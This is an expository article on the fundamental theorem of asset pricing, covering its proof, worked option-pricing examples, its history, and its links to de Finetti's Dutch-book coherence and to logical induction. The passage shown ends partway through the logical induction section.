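# The fundamental theorem of asset pricing, Dutch-book coherence and logical induction

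## What the fundamental theorem of asset pricing says

The fundamental theorem of asset pricing is a central result of mathematical finance. According to the theorem, a market has no arbitrage exactly when there is a set of probability weights on future outcomes under which the price of every asset equals its expected payoff, discounted for interest. An arbitrage is a set of trades that costs nothing, can never lose money and might make money.

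The theorem grew out of the pricing of options. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton published a formula for the price of a stock option that did not include the stock's expected return, and economists spent much of the following decade working out why. Outside finance, Bruno de Finetti had already applied a similar idea to betting odds, and a 2016 criterion called logical induction applies one to reasoners with limited computing power. John Wentworth has claimed that the theorem also helps predict which kinds of agent a process such as evolution will favour.

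### Assets, portfolios and arbitrage

The simplest version of the theorem has two dates, today and tomorrow, and a finite list of outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. Each asset has a price today and a payoff tomorrow that can depend on the outcome. Traders do not know which outcome will happen, but they agree on what each asset would pay in every outcome. One asset, a bond or bank account, pays the same in all of them. A portfolio specifies how many units of each asset a trader holds. Its cost is the total price of those units, and its payoff is their total payoff.

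Holdings can be negative. A negative bond holding means the trader has borrowed money, and a negative stock holding is a short sale, in which the trader borrows a share, sells it today, and has to buy one back tomorrow at tomorrow's price. The model also allows fractions of a share and ignores fees. Delbaen and Schachermayer (2006) concede in *The Mathematics of Arbitrage* that most people cannot trade like this, though large institutions can come close. The proof needs this idealisation because it relies on the trader being able to scale up or reverse any trade.

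An arbitrage is a portfolio that has a zero or negative cost, never pays a negative amount, and gains in at least one outcome that counts as possible. The gain may come today, because if a portfolio has a negative cost and pays zero tomorrow, the trader can bank the money and have it tomorrow in every outcome. The business press uses the word more loosely. Border (2016), in *Elementary Asset Pricing Theory*, points out that the "arbitrageurs" who buy shares in rumoured takeover targets are gambling, since they lose money when the merger falls through.

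The fundamental theorem of asset pricing describes what prices must look like if a market has no arbitrage. To show why one might suppose this, Delbaen and Schachermayer imagine that a dollar costs one euro in New York and 0.999 euros in Frankfurt. Anyone with access to both exchanges would buy dollars in Frankfurt and sell them in New York, on as large a scale as possible, and their trading would push the two prices together. This is a reason to think that arbitrage does not last, which is a weaker claim than that it never occurs. The theorem needs neither claim, because it takes the absence of arbitrage as an assumption.

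### The theorem and its proof

Number the outcomes 1 to m. Write P for an asset's price today, X(1), …, X(m) for its payoffs in the various outcomes, and r for the interest rate. The market has no arbitrage if and only if there are weights q₁, …, qₘ, all greater than zero and adding up to 1, such that every asset satisfies

P = [q₁X(1) + q₂X(2) + … + qₘX(m)] / (1 + r).

These weights form a pricing measure, also called a risk-neutral measure or an equivalent martingale measure. "Equivalent" means that the measure gives positive weight to exactly the outcomes that count as possible. Dividing an outcome's weight by 1 + r gives its state price, which is today's price of a claim that pays 1 tomorrow in that outcome and nothing otherwise.

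The easy direction is that if such weights exist, there is no arbitrage. Suppose there were one. Any money left over today can be banked, so that the portfolio costs exactly zero. By the pricing formula, its expected payoff under the weights is then zero. But the payoff is never negative and is positive somewhere, and every weight is positive, so the expected payoff must be more than zero, which is a contradiction.

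The other direction derives the weights from the absence of arbitrage alone, using a geometric proof that follows Delbaen and Schachermayer. We represent the result of a trade as a point with m coordinates, one for the gain or loss in each outcome. K is the set of all points that a trader can reach with portfolios of zero cost. Because traders can add, scale and reverse their trades, K is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. Absence of arbitrage means that the origin is the only point in K whose coordinates are all zero or more.

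Let D be the set of points whose coordinates are nonnegative and add up to 1. With two outcomes, D is the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and with three it is a triangle. K and D are disjoint, closed and convex, and D is bounded, so by the separating hyperplane theorem a flat boundary runs between them with a gap on either side. This means there are numbers z = (z₁, …, zₘ) and thresholds a < b such that z·k ≤ a for every k in K and z·d ≥ b for every d in D, where z·k means z₁k₁ + … + zₘkₘ.

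If z·k were nonzero for some trade k in K, the product of z with a large enough multiple of k or −k would exceed a. That multiple also belongs to K, where the product cannot exceed a, so z·k = 0 for every trade k in K. Hence a is at least zero and b is greater than zero. The corners of D are the points (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on, and the product of z with each corner is one coordinate of z. Every coordinate of z is therefore at least b, and so strictly positive. Dividing z by the sum of its coordinates gives q.

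The last step is to check that q gives the right prices. Borrowing P to buy one unit of an asset is a zero-cost trade, so it belongs to K and its expected gain under q is zero. The gain in each outcome is the asset's payoff minus (1 + r)P, so P equals the expected payoff under q divided by 1 + r, which is the pricing formula.

The choice of D keeps the weights away from zero. If K were separated only from the points whose coordinates are all strictly positive, the boundary may run along the edge of the positive region and give some possible outcome zero weight. A claim that paid only in that outcome would then be free, which is an arbitrage because the holder could gain and could not lose.

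Dybvig and Ross (2003), in *Arbitrage, State Prices and Portfolio Theory*, add a third condition equivalent to the other two: some agent who prefers more to less has a best portfolio. If there were an arbitrage, no such agent could have a best portfolio, because adding the arbitrage would improve any portfolio. To prove the converse, they construct a rather artificial agent, who need not exist in the market. This agent values consumption in each outcome at the state price, so every portfolio it can afford is equally good.

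### A stock and a call option

Let the interest rate be zero. A stock costs 100 today and will be worth either 120 or 90 tomorrow. If q is the weight on the rise, the pricing formula requires 120q + 90(1 − q) = 100, which gives a weight of 1/3 on the rise and 2/3 on the fall.

A call option with a strike price of 100 gives its holder the right to buy one share tomorrow for 100. The option will be worth 20 if the stock rises to 120 and nothing if it falls to 90. By the theorem, the price of the call is 1/3 × 20, or 6.67.

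A trader can reach the same number without any probabilities, by building the call out of stock and debt. Buy 2/3 of a share for 66.67 and borrow 60, at a net cost of 6.67. After a rise the shares are worth 80, and repaying the loan leaves 20. After a fall they are worth 60, and repaying the loan leaves nothing. The portfolio pays exactly what the call pays, so any other price for the call is an invitation. Suppose it sells for 8:

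| Trade | Cash today | Tomorrow at 120 | Tomorrow at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell one call | +8.00 | −20 | 0 |
| Buy 2/3 of a share | −66.67 | +80 | +60 |
| Borrow 60 | +60.00 | −60 | −60 |
| Total | +1.33 | 0 | 0 |

The trader keeps 1.33 whatever happens, and can make a thousand times as much by doing the trade a thousand times. If the call sold for 5, the trader could reverse the trades by buying the call, selling 2/3 of a share short and lending 60, and would keep 1.67.

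Nothing so far depended on how likely the stock is to rise. Suppose everyone agrees that it has a one-half chance of rising. The expected payoff of the call is then 10, and insurers have long priced claims by this kind of expectation. But anyone who pays 10 for the call gives the seller a riskless profit of 3.33. Delbaen and Schachermayer explain the discrepancy with a similar toy market. At even odds the stock is worth 105 on average but costs only 100, presumably because investors want compensation for risk. Plain expectation therefore gives the wrong price for the stock, and there is no reason to trust it for the call. The weights 1/3 and 2/3 are chosen to make the stock's weighted average payoff equal its price, whether or not they match anyone's beliefs.

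If the stock in the same market cost 90 today, the formula would give the rise a weight of 0 and the fall a weight of 1. A trader could then borrow 90, buy the stock, and end up with either 30 or nothing after repaying the loan.

### Complete and incomplete markets

With a third outcome, in which the stock is still worth 100 tomorrow, there are infinitely many pricing measures. If the weight on 120 is u, the weight on 90 must be 2u to keep the stock's expected value at 100, which leaves 1 − 3u for the middle outcome. All three weights are positive as long as u lies strictly between 0 and 1/3. The call still pays only in the top outcome, so its price under each measure is 20u, and any price strictly between 0 and 6.67 is free of arbitrage.

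The replication argument fails because the trader can choose only two quantities, shares and debt, but has three outcomes to match. The portfolio of 2/3 of a share and a debt of 60 now pays 20, 6.67 and 0, which is more than the call pays in the middle outcome. It still covers everything the seller of a call could owe, so its price is the upper limit on the call's price. *The Fundamental Theorems of Prevision and Asset Pricing* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2006) shows more generally that portfolios that always pay at least as much as a new asset bound its price from above, and portfolios that never pay more bound it from below.

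The permitted prices exclude both end points. At 6.67, a trader can sell the call, use the proceeds to buy the covering portfolio, and gain 6.67 if the stock does not move. At 0, a trader can get the call for free. With finitely many outcomes, the end points are always excluded when the two limits differ. But in *No Arbitrage*, Schachermayer constructs an infinite market in which the permitted prices form an interval that includes both end points, one of them or neither, depending on the payoff.

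A market is complete if trading in the available assets can reproduce every payoff. With finitely many outcomes and no arbitrage, a market is complete exactly when it has only one pricing measure. In a complete market, a trader can reproduce a claim that pays 1 in a given outcome and nothing elsewhere. The cost of reproducing it fixes the weight on that outcome, so there can be no second measure. In an incomplete market, weight can be shifted among the outcomes without changing the price of any traded asset. In the example, this means taking a little weight from the middle outcome and giving one third of it to the top outcome and two thirds to the bottom. If the shift is small enough, all the weights stay positive and the result is a second pricing measure. *A stochastic calculus model of continuous trading* (Harrison and Pliska, 1983) proved the corresponding equivalence for a general model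 with continuous trading.

Trading the call can itself complete the market. Suppose buyers and sellers settle on a price of 4. Then 20u = 4, so the weights on 120, 100 and 90 must be 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5. A put option with a strike of 100, which is the right to sell a share for 100, pays 10 in the bottom outcome, so it must now also cost 4. The call's own price comes from supply and demand, which depend on the traders' tastes and beliefs. Any other price in the interval would also have been free of arbitrage. Even an incomplete market determines some prices, because traders can reproduce a payoff if and only if all the pricing measures agree on its discounted value, as Pliska (2010) notes in *The Harrison-Pliska Story*.

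### Several periods

With more than one trading date, a trader can revise the portfolio along the way. The theorem requires that each decision use only what the trader knows at the time and that the strategy be self-financing, meaning that no money enters or leaves the portfolio after the start. The trader must therefore fund every purchase by selling or borrowing within the portfolio.

Suppose the stock in the example moves twice, rising 20 per cent or falling 10 per cent each time. It is worth 144 after two rises, 108 after one rise and one fall, and 81 after two falls. A call with a strike of 100 on the second date then pays 44, 8 or 0. Working backwards with the weights 1/3 and 2/3 gives the call a value of 20 after a first rise, 2.67 after a first fall, and 8.44 today. A seller who receives 8.44 can hedge by holding about 0.58 of a share at first, then a whole share if the stock has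 risen or about 0.30 if it has fallen, borrowing or repaying as needed. On every path, the hedge ends up worth exactly what the seller owes. Two assets are therefore enough to complete a market with four possible paths, because the trader can rebalance. This is the two-step case of the Cox-Ross-Rubinstein, or binomial, model.

Under the pricing measure the discounted price of each asset is a martingale. Duffie (1994), in *Martingales, Arbitrage, and Portfolio Choice*, describes a martingale, roughly, as a process whose current value is an unbiased predictor of its value at any later time. In symbols,

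today's discounted price = E[tomorrow's discounted price | what traders know today],

with the expectation taken under the pricing measure. In the two-step example the stock is at 120 after a rise, and 1/3 × 144 + 2/3 × 108 is indeed 120.

The proof barely changes. K becomes the set of discounted final gains from all self-financing strategies that start with nothing. This set is still a linear subspace, so the separation argument gives positive weights under which every strategy has an expected gain of zero. One such strategy buys a share with borrowed money at a given date if some event has happened by then, and sells it at the next date. Its expected gain can be zero for every event and every date only if the discounted price is a martingale under these weights. A gambler who believed in this pricing measure would therefore consider every trading strategy a fair bet.

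### Who proved what

Stephen Ross usually gets credit for the first version of the theorem, but a common mistake is to cite Ross (1976), *The Arbitrage Theory of Capital Asset Pricing*, which proves a different result. In that paper, Ross assumes that each asset's return is its expected return, plus its exposure to a few common factors, plus noise of its own. In a large portfolio the noise nearly averages out, so an asset's expected return should depend roughly linearly on its exposures. This result is approximate, with the squared deviations from the linear rule having a finite sum however many assets there are. It also needs assumptions about investors, including that they share the same expectations and that at least one non-negligible investor has bounded risk aversion. The fundamental theorem is exact and needs no factor model.

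The linear pricing result is in two other papers by Ross. One is "Return, Risk, and Arbitrage", a chapter in an edited volume that bibliographies date to 1976 or 1977, and the other is "A Simple Approach to the Valuation of Risky Streams" (1978). Dybvig and Ross credit both papers and earlier work by Cox and Ross, and list the factor-model paper separately. They also trace the factor model partly to the edited chapter, so the sources are easy to confuse.

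According to Walter Schachermayer's history, *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, Ross's 1978 paper contains the first precise version of the theorem. Ross started with a set of marketed payoffs and their prices. He used a separation argument to show that, if there is no arbitrage, a linear rule can extend those prices to all payoffs and never assign a negative price to a payoff that cannot lose money. But he separated the trades from the interior of the positive region, so his rule could give a possible outcome a weight of zero. With infinitely many outcomes, the rule might not correspond to a probability measure.

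In a 1979 paper on arbitrage in multiperiod markets, J. Michael Harrison and David Kreps required the pricing rule to be strictly positive and connected it to martingales. Duffie credits them with introducing the equivalent martingale measure in more or less its definitive form. They called a market viable if some agent who prefers more to less could find an optimal strategy at the given prices, and they proved that a market is viable exactly when it has an equivalent martingale measure.

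*Martingales and stochastic integrals in the theory of continuous trading* (Harrison and Pliska, 1981) includes the theorem that, with finitely many outcomes and dates, a market has no arbitrage if and only if it has an equivalent martingale measure. Most of the paper is about continuous trading, and it characterises complete markets in that setting. The name "fundamental theorem of asset pricing" came later, apparently from a 1987 dictionary article by Dybvig and Ross.

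### Infinite markets and free lunches

Robert Dalang, Andrew Morton and Walter Willinger proved in 1990 that the absence of arbitrage still guarantees an equivalent martingale measure when there are infinitely many outcomes, as long as there are finitely many assets and trading dates. The proof is much harder than for finitely many outcomes. The guarantee can fail with infinitely many assets or dates, and continuous trading, the setting of the Black-Scholes formula, has infinitely many dates.

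Schervish and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong. The outcomes are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and any finite set of them counts as negligible. For each number there is an asset that pays 1 if that number comes up, and its price is 0. A sure payment of 1 costs 1. A trader who combines finitely many of these assets cannot make an arbitrage, because the free ones pay only in negligible outcomes. But for any N, the trader can build a portfolio that pays 1/n in each outcome n up to N and 1/N in all the others. This portfolio costs 1/N and pays at least 1/n in every outcome n. By choosing a large enough N, the trader can therefore secure a payoff of at least 1/n, which is positive in every outcome, for as little as they like, though never for nothing. No ordinary probability measure fits these prices either, since every number would have probability 0 and the probabilities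 would have to add up to 1.

In the proof for a finite market, K is a definite distance from D. In an infinite market, that distance can shrink to zero because the results of trading can come arbitrarily close to a riskless gain without reaching it. There may then be no boundary between K and D with strictly positive weights. In 1981, Kreps solved this by ruling out the limits as well. His "no free lunch" condition forbids any payoff that is never negative and sometimes positive from being a limit of what traders can get at zero cost, where they may also throw money away. This restores the theorem in great generality, but the limits are so abstract that it is hard to say what a trader would actually be doing.

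Delbaen and Schachermayer found a condition that is easier to interpret. They first require every strategy to respect a finite credit line. Otherwise a gambler with endless rounds and endless credit could be sure of winning eventually by doubling the stake after each loss. A market has a "free lunch with vanishing risk" if there is a payoff, never negative and positive with some probability, that traders can achieve with a shortfall of at most 1/n, however large n is. Schachermayer suggests thinking of 1/n as one cent. In 1994 the two proved that, when prices don't have unboundedly large jumps, a market has no such free lunch if and only if there is an equivalent measure under which prices are local martingales, a slight weakening of martingales. In 1998 they removed the restriction on jumps, but had to weaken "martingale" once more.

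## Whether arbitrage-free prices are coherent beliefs

The weights in a pricing measure have the form of probabilities, but treating them as a trader's beliefs requires assuming that an extra dollar is worth the same to the trader in every outcome. Investors who care about risk generally violate this assumption. In 1931, more than forty years before finance had its theorem, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used nearly identical mathematics to derive probabilities from betting odds in much the same way, and he took those probabilities to be beliefs.

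### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti imagined a bookmaker who quotes a price for a ticket on each event. The ticket pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The bookmaker must buy or sell any number of tickets at the quoted price, whichever the customer chooses. Maggis (2023), in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*, translates de Finetti's reason for this set-up. A love or fear of risk might influence the price in a single bet, but someone who has to accept every bet in both directions must respect certain restrictions, which are the theorems of probability.

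A Dutch book is a finite set of bets, each acceptable at the stated prices, that together lose money in every outcome. Prices are coherent if they admit no Dutch book. De Finetti proved that prices are coherent if and only if they are probabilities, meaning that no price is negative, a ticket that is sure to pay 1 costs 1, and the price of a ticket on either of two mutually exclusive events is the sum of their separate prices.

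Suppose a bookmaker charges 0.30 each for tickets on horses A and B, and 0.70 for a ticket that pays if either wins. A customer buys the first two for 0.60 and sells the third for 0.70. The payoffs cancel whichever horse wins, so the bookmaker loses 0.10. If the third ticket cost 0.50, the customer would reverse the trades. Breaking either of the other two rules also guarantees a loss. A bookmaker who sets a negative price pays customers to take a ticket that can never lose them money, and if the price of a certain event isn't 1, customers can profit by buying below 1 or selling above it. Conversely, if the prices are probabilities, no combination of bets can lose in every outcome, for the same reason that a pricing measure rules out arbitrage.

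De Finetti also priced "called-off" bets. A ticket on E given F pays 1 if both events happen, pays nothing if only F happens, and refunds its price if F does not happen. Coherence requires the price of "E and F" to equal the price of E given F times the price of F, which is the usual rule for conditional probability.

### The free ticket

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane distinguish coherence from the absence of arbitrage. Coherence requires a positive linear functional, which is a pricing rule that respects addition and scaling and never gives a negative price to a payoff that cannot be negative. The absence of arbitrage requires a strictly positive one, which also gives a positive price to any payoff that is never negative and sometimes positive. With finitely many outcomes, the price is a weighted sum of the payoffs in each outcome, and the weights must be at least zero for coherence and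 greater than zero for the absence of arbitrage.

Their example is a bet that pays 1 or 0 and has a price of 0. Selling it is foolish, because the seller can lose and cannot gain. But the seller loses nothing if the bet pays 0, so there is no sure loss and the price is coherent. For the buyer, the same bet is an arbitrage, as was the stock that cost 90 today and would be worth 120 or 90 tomorrow. Every incoherent set of prices allows arbitrage, because anyone who takes the other side of a Dutch book gains in every outcome, but some coherent sets of prices allow it too.

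The difference also affects which prices a new asset can have. In the market with three outcomes, a call option could have any price strictly between 0 and 6.67 without creating an arbitrage. Maggis proves a version of another of de Finetti's theorems, in which the coherent prices for a new asset form an interval that includes its endpoints, so a coherent bookmaker could also quote 0 or 6.67 for the call.

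If the list of outcomes is finite, it is plausible that a sensible believer should meet the stricter standard too, because there is little reason to give away tickets on something that might happen. Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, shows that an agent avoids accepting bets that can lose in a given outcome and never gain elsewhere exactly when that outcome has positive probability. But if a dart can land on any point of a line, no probability distribution can give every point a positive weight, even though the dart must land on one of them. Finance avoids this problem by deciding beforehand which events count as impossible.

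A second gap between coherence and the absence of arbitrage appears when there are infinitely many outcomes. De Finetti's theorem only requires probabilities to add up over finitely many events, and a Dutch book must make the bettor lose at least some fixed positive amount in every outcome. The market in which a bet on any single whole number cost 0 and a sure payment of 1 cost 1 is therefore coherent. Schervish and colleagues find that such merely finitely additive prices allow a free lunch in Kreps's sense. Maggis gives a starker example, in which the outcome is a number greater than 0 and at most 1, and an asset that costs nothing pays that number. The buyer is certain to gain, yet the price is coherent because the gain can be arbitrarily small.

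It isn't obvious that finance should reject these prices. *Finitely Additive Equivalent Martingale Measures*, by Berti, Pratelli and Rigo, argues that the economic reasons for using a pricing measure do not depend on infinite sums. In one example, a price moves up or down by 1 at each of infinitely many tosses of a coin that favours downward moves. There is no arbitrage, since both moves are always possible, and any pricing measure must treat each toss as fair. Under an ordinary probability measure, fair tosses make the average move tend to zero with probability one, but traders give this event probability zero because the coin is biased. A finitely additive measure can treat every finite run of tosses as fair and still give probability zero to whatever traders rule out. It also gives probability zero to some events that they consider possible, so it satisfies de Finetti's standard but not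 the strict one.

### Wentworth's missing link

De Finetti started from prices, but many later versions of the argument start from an agent who already values an uncertain prospect by a weighted sum of the values of its outcomes. They then use Dutch books to show that the weights must be probabilities. John Wentworth objects that this leaves the weighted sum itself unjustified, since arguments against circular preferences only supply a utility function when there is no uncertainty, and Dutch books only restrict the weights. He calls the fundamental theorem of asset pricing the missing link because it derives the weighted sum from the absence of arbitrage.

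Wentworth gives an informal proof by counting equations and unknowns. With N assets and M outcomes, an arbitrage requires N quantities that satisfy M + 1 conditions, one for the payoff in each outcome and one for the cost. The weights are M numbers that must satisfy N conditions, one for each asset's price. A system of equations can usually be solved if it has at least as many unknowns as equations. So, special cases aside, weights should exist if M is at least N, and an arbitrage should exist otherwise.

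Suppose the stock that will be worth 120 or 90 costs 130 today, and the interest rate is zero. There are two assets, the stock and the bond, and two outcomes, so by the count, weights should exist and arbitrage should not. The weights do exist, but they are 4/3 on the rise and −1/3 on the fall. There is also an arbitrage, because an investor can sell a share short, lend the 130, and keep 10 or 40 after buying the share back tomorrow. The count fails because the conditions for an arbitrage are inequalities, which are easier to satisfy than equations.

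Wentworth concedes that the weights might be negative or fail to add up to 1, and relies on Dutch book arguments for those cases. Those arguments work in this example. A trader who lends 4 and shorts 1/30 of a share holds the equivalent of a ticket that pays 1 after a fall and nothing after a rise. The ticket costs −1/3, so the trader is paid 1/3 to take it.

This repair fails in an incomplete market. If the stock's price is 100 again and the third outcome, in which it stays at 100, is restored, then weights of 1/2 on 120, −1/2 on 100 and 1 on 90 add up to 1 and price both assets correctly. The market has no arbitrage, and nobody can exploit the negative weight because no combination of shares and debt pays only in the middle outcome. The proof must therefore show that some of the infinitely many solutions have only positive weights. Wentworth's conclusion is right, but it needs the longer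 proof by separating hyperplane, because counting equations doesn't establish that such solutions exist.

I would also hesitate over "missing".

De Finetti's argument already derives the additivity of prices from the threat of a sure loss, as the horse race showed. *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (Nau and McCardle, 1991) derives both his theorem and the asset pricing theorem from a single result about linear inequalities, with interest added in the second case. Only versions that begin with expected utility lack the link. The theorem gives a weighted sum of money, which is not yet a weighted sum of utilities.

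### Probability times the value of money

Wentworth suggests that when several pricing measures fit the same prices, each corresponds to a different prior, or set of initial beliefs. Even if only one pricing measure fits, its probabilities need not match anyone's beliefs.

Take the stock at 100 again, with its weights of 1/3 on the rise to 120 and 2/3 on the fall to 90. Suppose a trader thinks the two equally likely, but would value an extra dollar twice as much after a fall, perhaps because her job is also at risk then. Buying a small amount of stock offers her an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 10 per share. Since the lost dollars matter twice as much, she is indifferent. In general, at the prices where a trader is content to stop trading,

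weight on an outcome = (probability × marginal utility of money in that outcome) / (sum of these products over all outcomes).

For this trader the products are 1/2 × 1 and 1/2 × 2, which become 1/3 and 2/3 when scaled to sum to 1. A second trader might think that the stock has a three-in-four chance of rising and value money six times as much after a fall. The products are then 3/4 and 6/4, which scale to the same weights. This trader could value money so much more after a fall because they bought so much stock that a fall would be painful.

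Nau and McCardle report a 1988 result by Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler that extends the problem to almost any method of measuring beliefs through transactions. If a person's wealth is correlated with the event, the method measures the product of their probability and marginal utility. People often have a stake in the events others want their opinion on. In a complete market, trade continues until this product is the same for everyone, whatever their beliefs. Kadane and Winkler found this consequence unreasonable, but Nau and McCardle accept it. They compare beliefs and utilities to entropy in thermodynamics, which nobody observes directly, although temperature is easy to measure. On their view, the product is all that economic behaviour reveals and all that a theory of rational choice needs. Nau adds in a later book that the pricing measure is not even the average of the traders' beliefs.

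Their example of an investment decision makes this more persuasive. A plant will bring in 180 in a good state and 60 in a bad one, and a company thinks the two equally likely. A security that pays 36 or 12 in the same states costs 20, and the interest rate is 8 per cent. The company can build now for 104, or buy a licence to wait a year and then build for 112.32 if the state is good. The licence therefore yields 67.68 in the good state and nothing in the bad one. The security's expected return is 20 per cent, and discounting the licence's expected payoff at that rate gives a value of 28.20. But the security's price implies a weight of 0.4 on the good state, and using that weight and discounting at the interest rate gives 25.07. The second figure is right, because buying 2.82 units of the security and borrowing 31.33 produces the same payoff for 25.07. If the company can trade the security,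 it should use the market's weights to value the licence, even though it still thinks the two states equally likely.

On this view, the pricing measure can guide decisions but is a poor guide to what people think. De Finetti's reading of prices as beliefs still holds if an extra dollar is worth the same in every outcome. That may be nearly true for a small bet on a distant football match, but it is not true for a bet on the stock market by someone whose pension depends on it.

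A related difficulty arises even without risk aversion. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, discusses the objection that expected utility, and not the degree of belief alone, determines what an agent should pay for a bet. Suppose someone is 60 per cent confident of rain and 60 per cent confident of no rain. If she pays 0.60 for a ticket on each, she spends 1.20 and gets back 1. But if she calculates the expected value of a rain ticket at price x, she gives a weight of 0.6 to gaining 1 − x and a weight of 0.6 to losing x, so she breaks even at 0.50. The same is true of the other ticket, so the two together cost her 1 and the Dutch book no longer works, although her beliefs are still incoherent.

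### Adding bets together

A Dutch book usually needs several bets, and the agent has to accept all of them. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) identifies the premise behind this as the package principle, which says that if an agent ought to pay X for one bet and Y for another, she ought to pay X + Y for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a counterexample. A man has four dollars and needs two for the bus. He might stake two dollars on either of two bets for the chance of buying a newspaper to read on the way, but refuse to take both together because he would have to walk home if he lost both.

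Nau and McCardle reply by shrinking the stakes. They call a gamble acceptable if the agent would take it at any sufficiently small scale. If each bet cost two cents, the man could take both and still catch the bus, though he would still be sure to lose a few cents. Ramsey had already noticed that people may not bother with trifles, which limits this as a description of behaviour. Small bets do not change how much money is worth in each outcome, so acceptable bets can still be added together. But money may already be worth more in some outcomes than in others, so the agent's betting rates measure probability times marginal utility rather than probability alone.

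*Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* (Armendt 1993) treats the betting as a dramatic illustration of an inconsistency. Tickets on horses A and B together pay the same as a ticket on "A or B". Someone who values the pair at 0.60 and the single ticket at 0.70 has given one thing two values, and refusing to bet does not remove that flaw. This argument does not resolve the case of the man at the bus stop, who can put a single value on the pair of bets as long as it need not be the sum of their separate values.

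The objection is weaker in a market, where a customer can buy a ticket on A from one person and a ticket on B from another, so neither seller has to consider the combination. The asset pricing theorem assumes that prices stay the same however much a trader buys, but it assumes no principle about how one person should value a package. Its conclusion is about a list of prices, and possibly no single person would accept all the trades at those prices.

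### Separate buying and selling prices

De Finetti's bookmaker quotes one price at which he will both buy and sell, but most people would rather set their buying price below their selling price. Nau and McCardle allow this gap. In their version of the theorem, an agent is safe from a sure loss exactly when some probability distribution gives every acceptable gamble an expected value of at least zero. Usually many distributions meet this condition.

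Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will happen, and a ticket on an outcome pays 1 if that outcome happens. An agent will buy a ticket on the first at 0.20 and sell one at 0.40, and will buy a ticket on the second at 0.30 and sell one at 0.50. Any distribution that puts the first probability between 0.20 and 0.40 and the second between 0.30 and 0.50 is consistent with these prices. The third probability then lies between 0.10 and 0.50. If the agent also offered to buy a ticket on the third at 0.60, an opponent could sell her all three tickets for 1.10 and pay out only 1.

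The supporting distributions form a convex set, so any mixture of two of them is also in the set. An incomplete market has such a set because the assets that would determine the weights do not exist, while this one arises because the agent declines to trade at prices inside the gap. Nau considers probability intervals the more realistic description of belief. But the intervals still bound the product of probability and marginal utility, so a wide gap could reflect uncertainty about either.

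A market with several traders is free of arbitrage if and only if their sets of probability distributions have a distribution in common. If one trader sells a ticket at 0.40 and another buys it at 0.50, a third party can make 0.10 by trading with both, even though each is coherent. When the sets overlap, the overlap can be much smaller than any of them, so the market can have little or no gap between buying and selling prices while every trader's beliefs are rather vague.

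### Prices and beliefs over time

The martingale condition connects prices at different dates. Its nearest counterpart for beliefs is conditionalisation, the rule that someone who learns B and nothing else should set her new probability for A equal to her old probability for A given B.

Suppose an agent prices a ticket on B at 0.50 and a called-off ticket on A given B at 0.60, but plans to price A at 0.50 if she learns B. A bookie who knows this sells her the called-off ticket for 0.60. If B happens, he buys a ticket on A from her at 0.50. Its payoff covers whatever he owes her, so he keeps 0.10. If B does not happen, he refunds her and breaks even. This is already an arbitrage, but a Dutch book must win in every outcome, so it needs a side bet, as Armendt notes. If the bookie also sells the agent, for 0.05, a ticket that pays 0.10 if B happens, he gains 0.05 whether or not B happens.

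The martingale condition rules out profits from the same kind of conditional plan. Both arguments depend on knowing the future prices for each possible course of events. A financial model lists these prices, but a person may have no settled plan for revising her beliefs, in which case the bookie cannot construct the strategy in advance. Nau therefore treats Bayes' rule as a condition on the prices an agent quotes at one time, not as a model of learning. Her price today for A given B must be consistent with her other prices today, but if she quotes a different price tomorrow, she may just have changed her mind.

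Trading over time also complicates the claim that no-arbitrage is the stronger condition. *The Principle of Coherence* (Shafer and Zheng, 2004) defines a game of several moves as coherent if no opportunity for a sure gain can arise at any stage. In one example, the market first chooses 0 or 1, and an investor who then decides to play receives that number. If the market chooses 0 with probability one, there is no arbitrage at the start, because the usual definition of arbitrage ignores events of probability zero. But choosing 1 is still a legal move, and it would give the investor a sure gain, so the game is not coherent under this definition.

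A trader who conditionalises perfectly also doesn't have to regard prices as a martingale. The trader who thinks a rise and a fall equally likely expects the stock to gain value, but will still pay only 100 for it today. Her probability for any event is a martingale under her own beliefs, but the stock price is not. Nau and McCardle point out that if her prices change overnight, an observer would generally find it hard to tell whether she has learned something or has become richer, poorer or more cautious.

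## Logical induction: prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Coherence is too strict a requirement for anyone who has to work out what is true. For example, nobody knows whether the digit of pi at position 10^1,000,000 is a 7, so 0.10 seems a sensible price for a ticket on that claim. But the definition of pi fixes the digit, so it is the same in every possible outcome, and the only coherent price is 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 if it is not. Anyone who knew the digit could make a Dutch book against a price of 0.10. Every theorem of mathematics is also true in every possible outcome, so a coherent bookmaker would have to be certain of all of them from the start.

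A computer cannot supply such prices either. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, looked for probabilities over the sentences of arithmetic that equal 1 for every theorem and add up correctly when two sentences provably exclude each other. The best they could find were computable only in the limit, meaning that a program can output estimates that converge on the right value but never shows how close the latest estimate is.

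*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens the requirement that no bettor can exploit the prices. It considers only bettors who can find their bets with a limited amount of computation, and it rules out only winnings that grow without limit. A sequence of prices that meets this weaker requirement is called a logical inductor.

### The criterion

In a hypothetical market, a share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day a reasoner posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence and, like de Finetti's bookmaker, must buy or sell any number of shares at that price. The prices serve as the reasoner's probabilities.

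A deductive process outputs theorems over time. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, each containing the one before. In the standard example, the set for day n holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything the deductive process has published so far true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. A plausible world can still contain a contradiction that nobody has found. For example, a world where the distant digit of pi is a 7 and a world where it is a 3 can both be plausible until the deductive process reaches that digit. Plausible worlds correspond to the possible outcomes in finance, except that the set of plausible worlds shrinks as the deductive process publishes more theorems.

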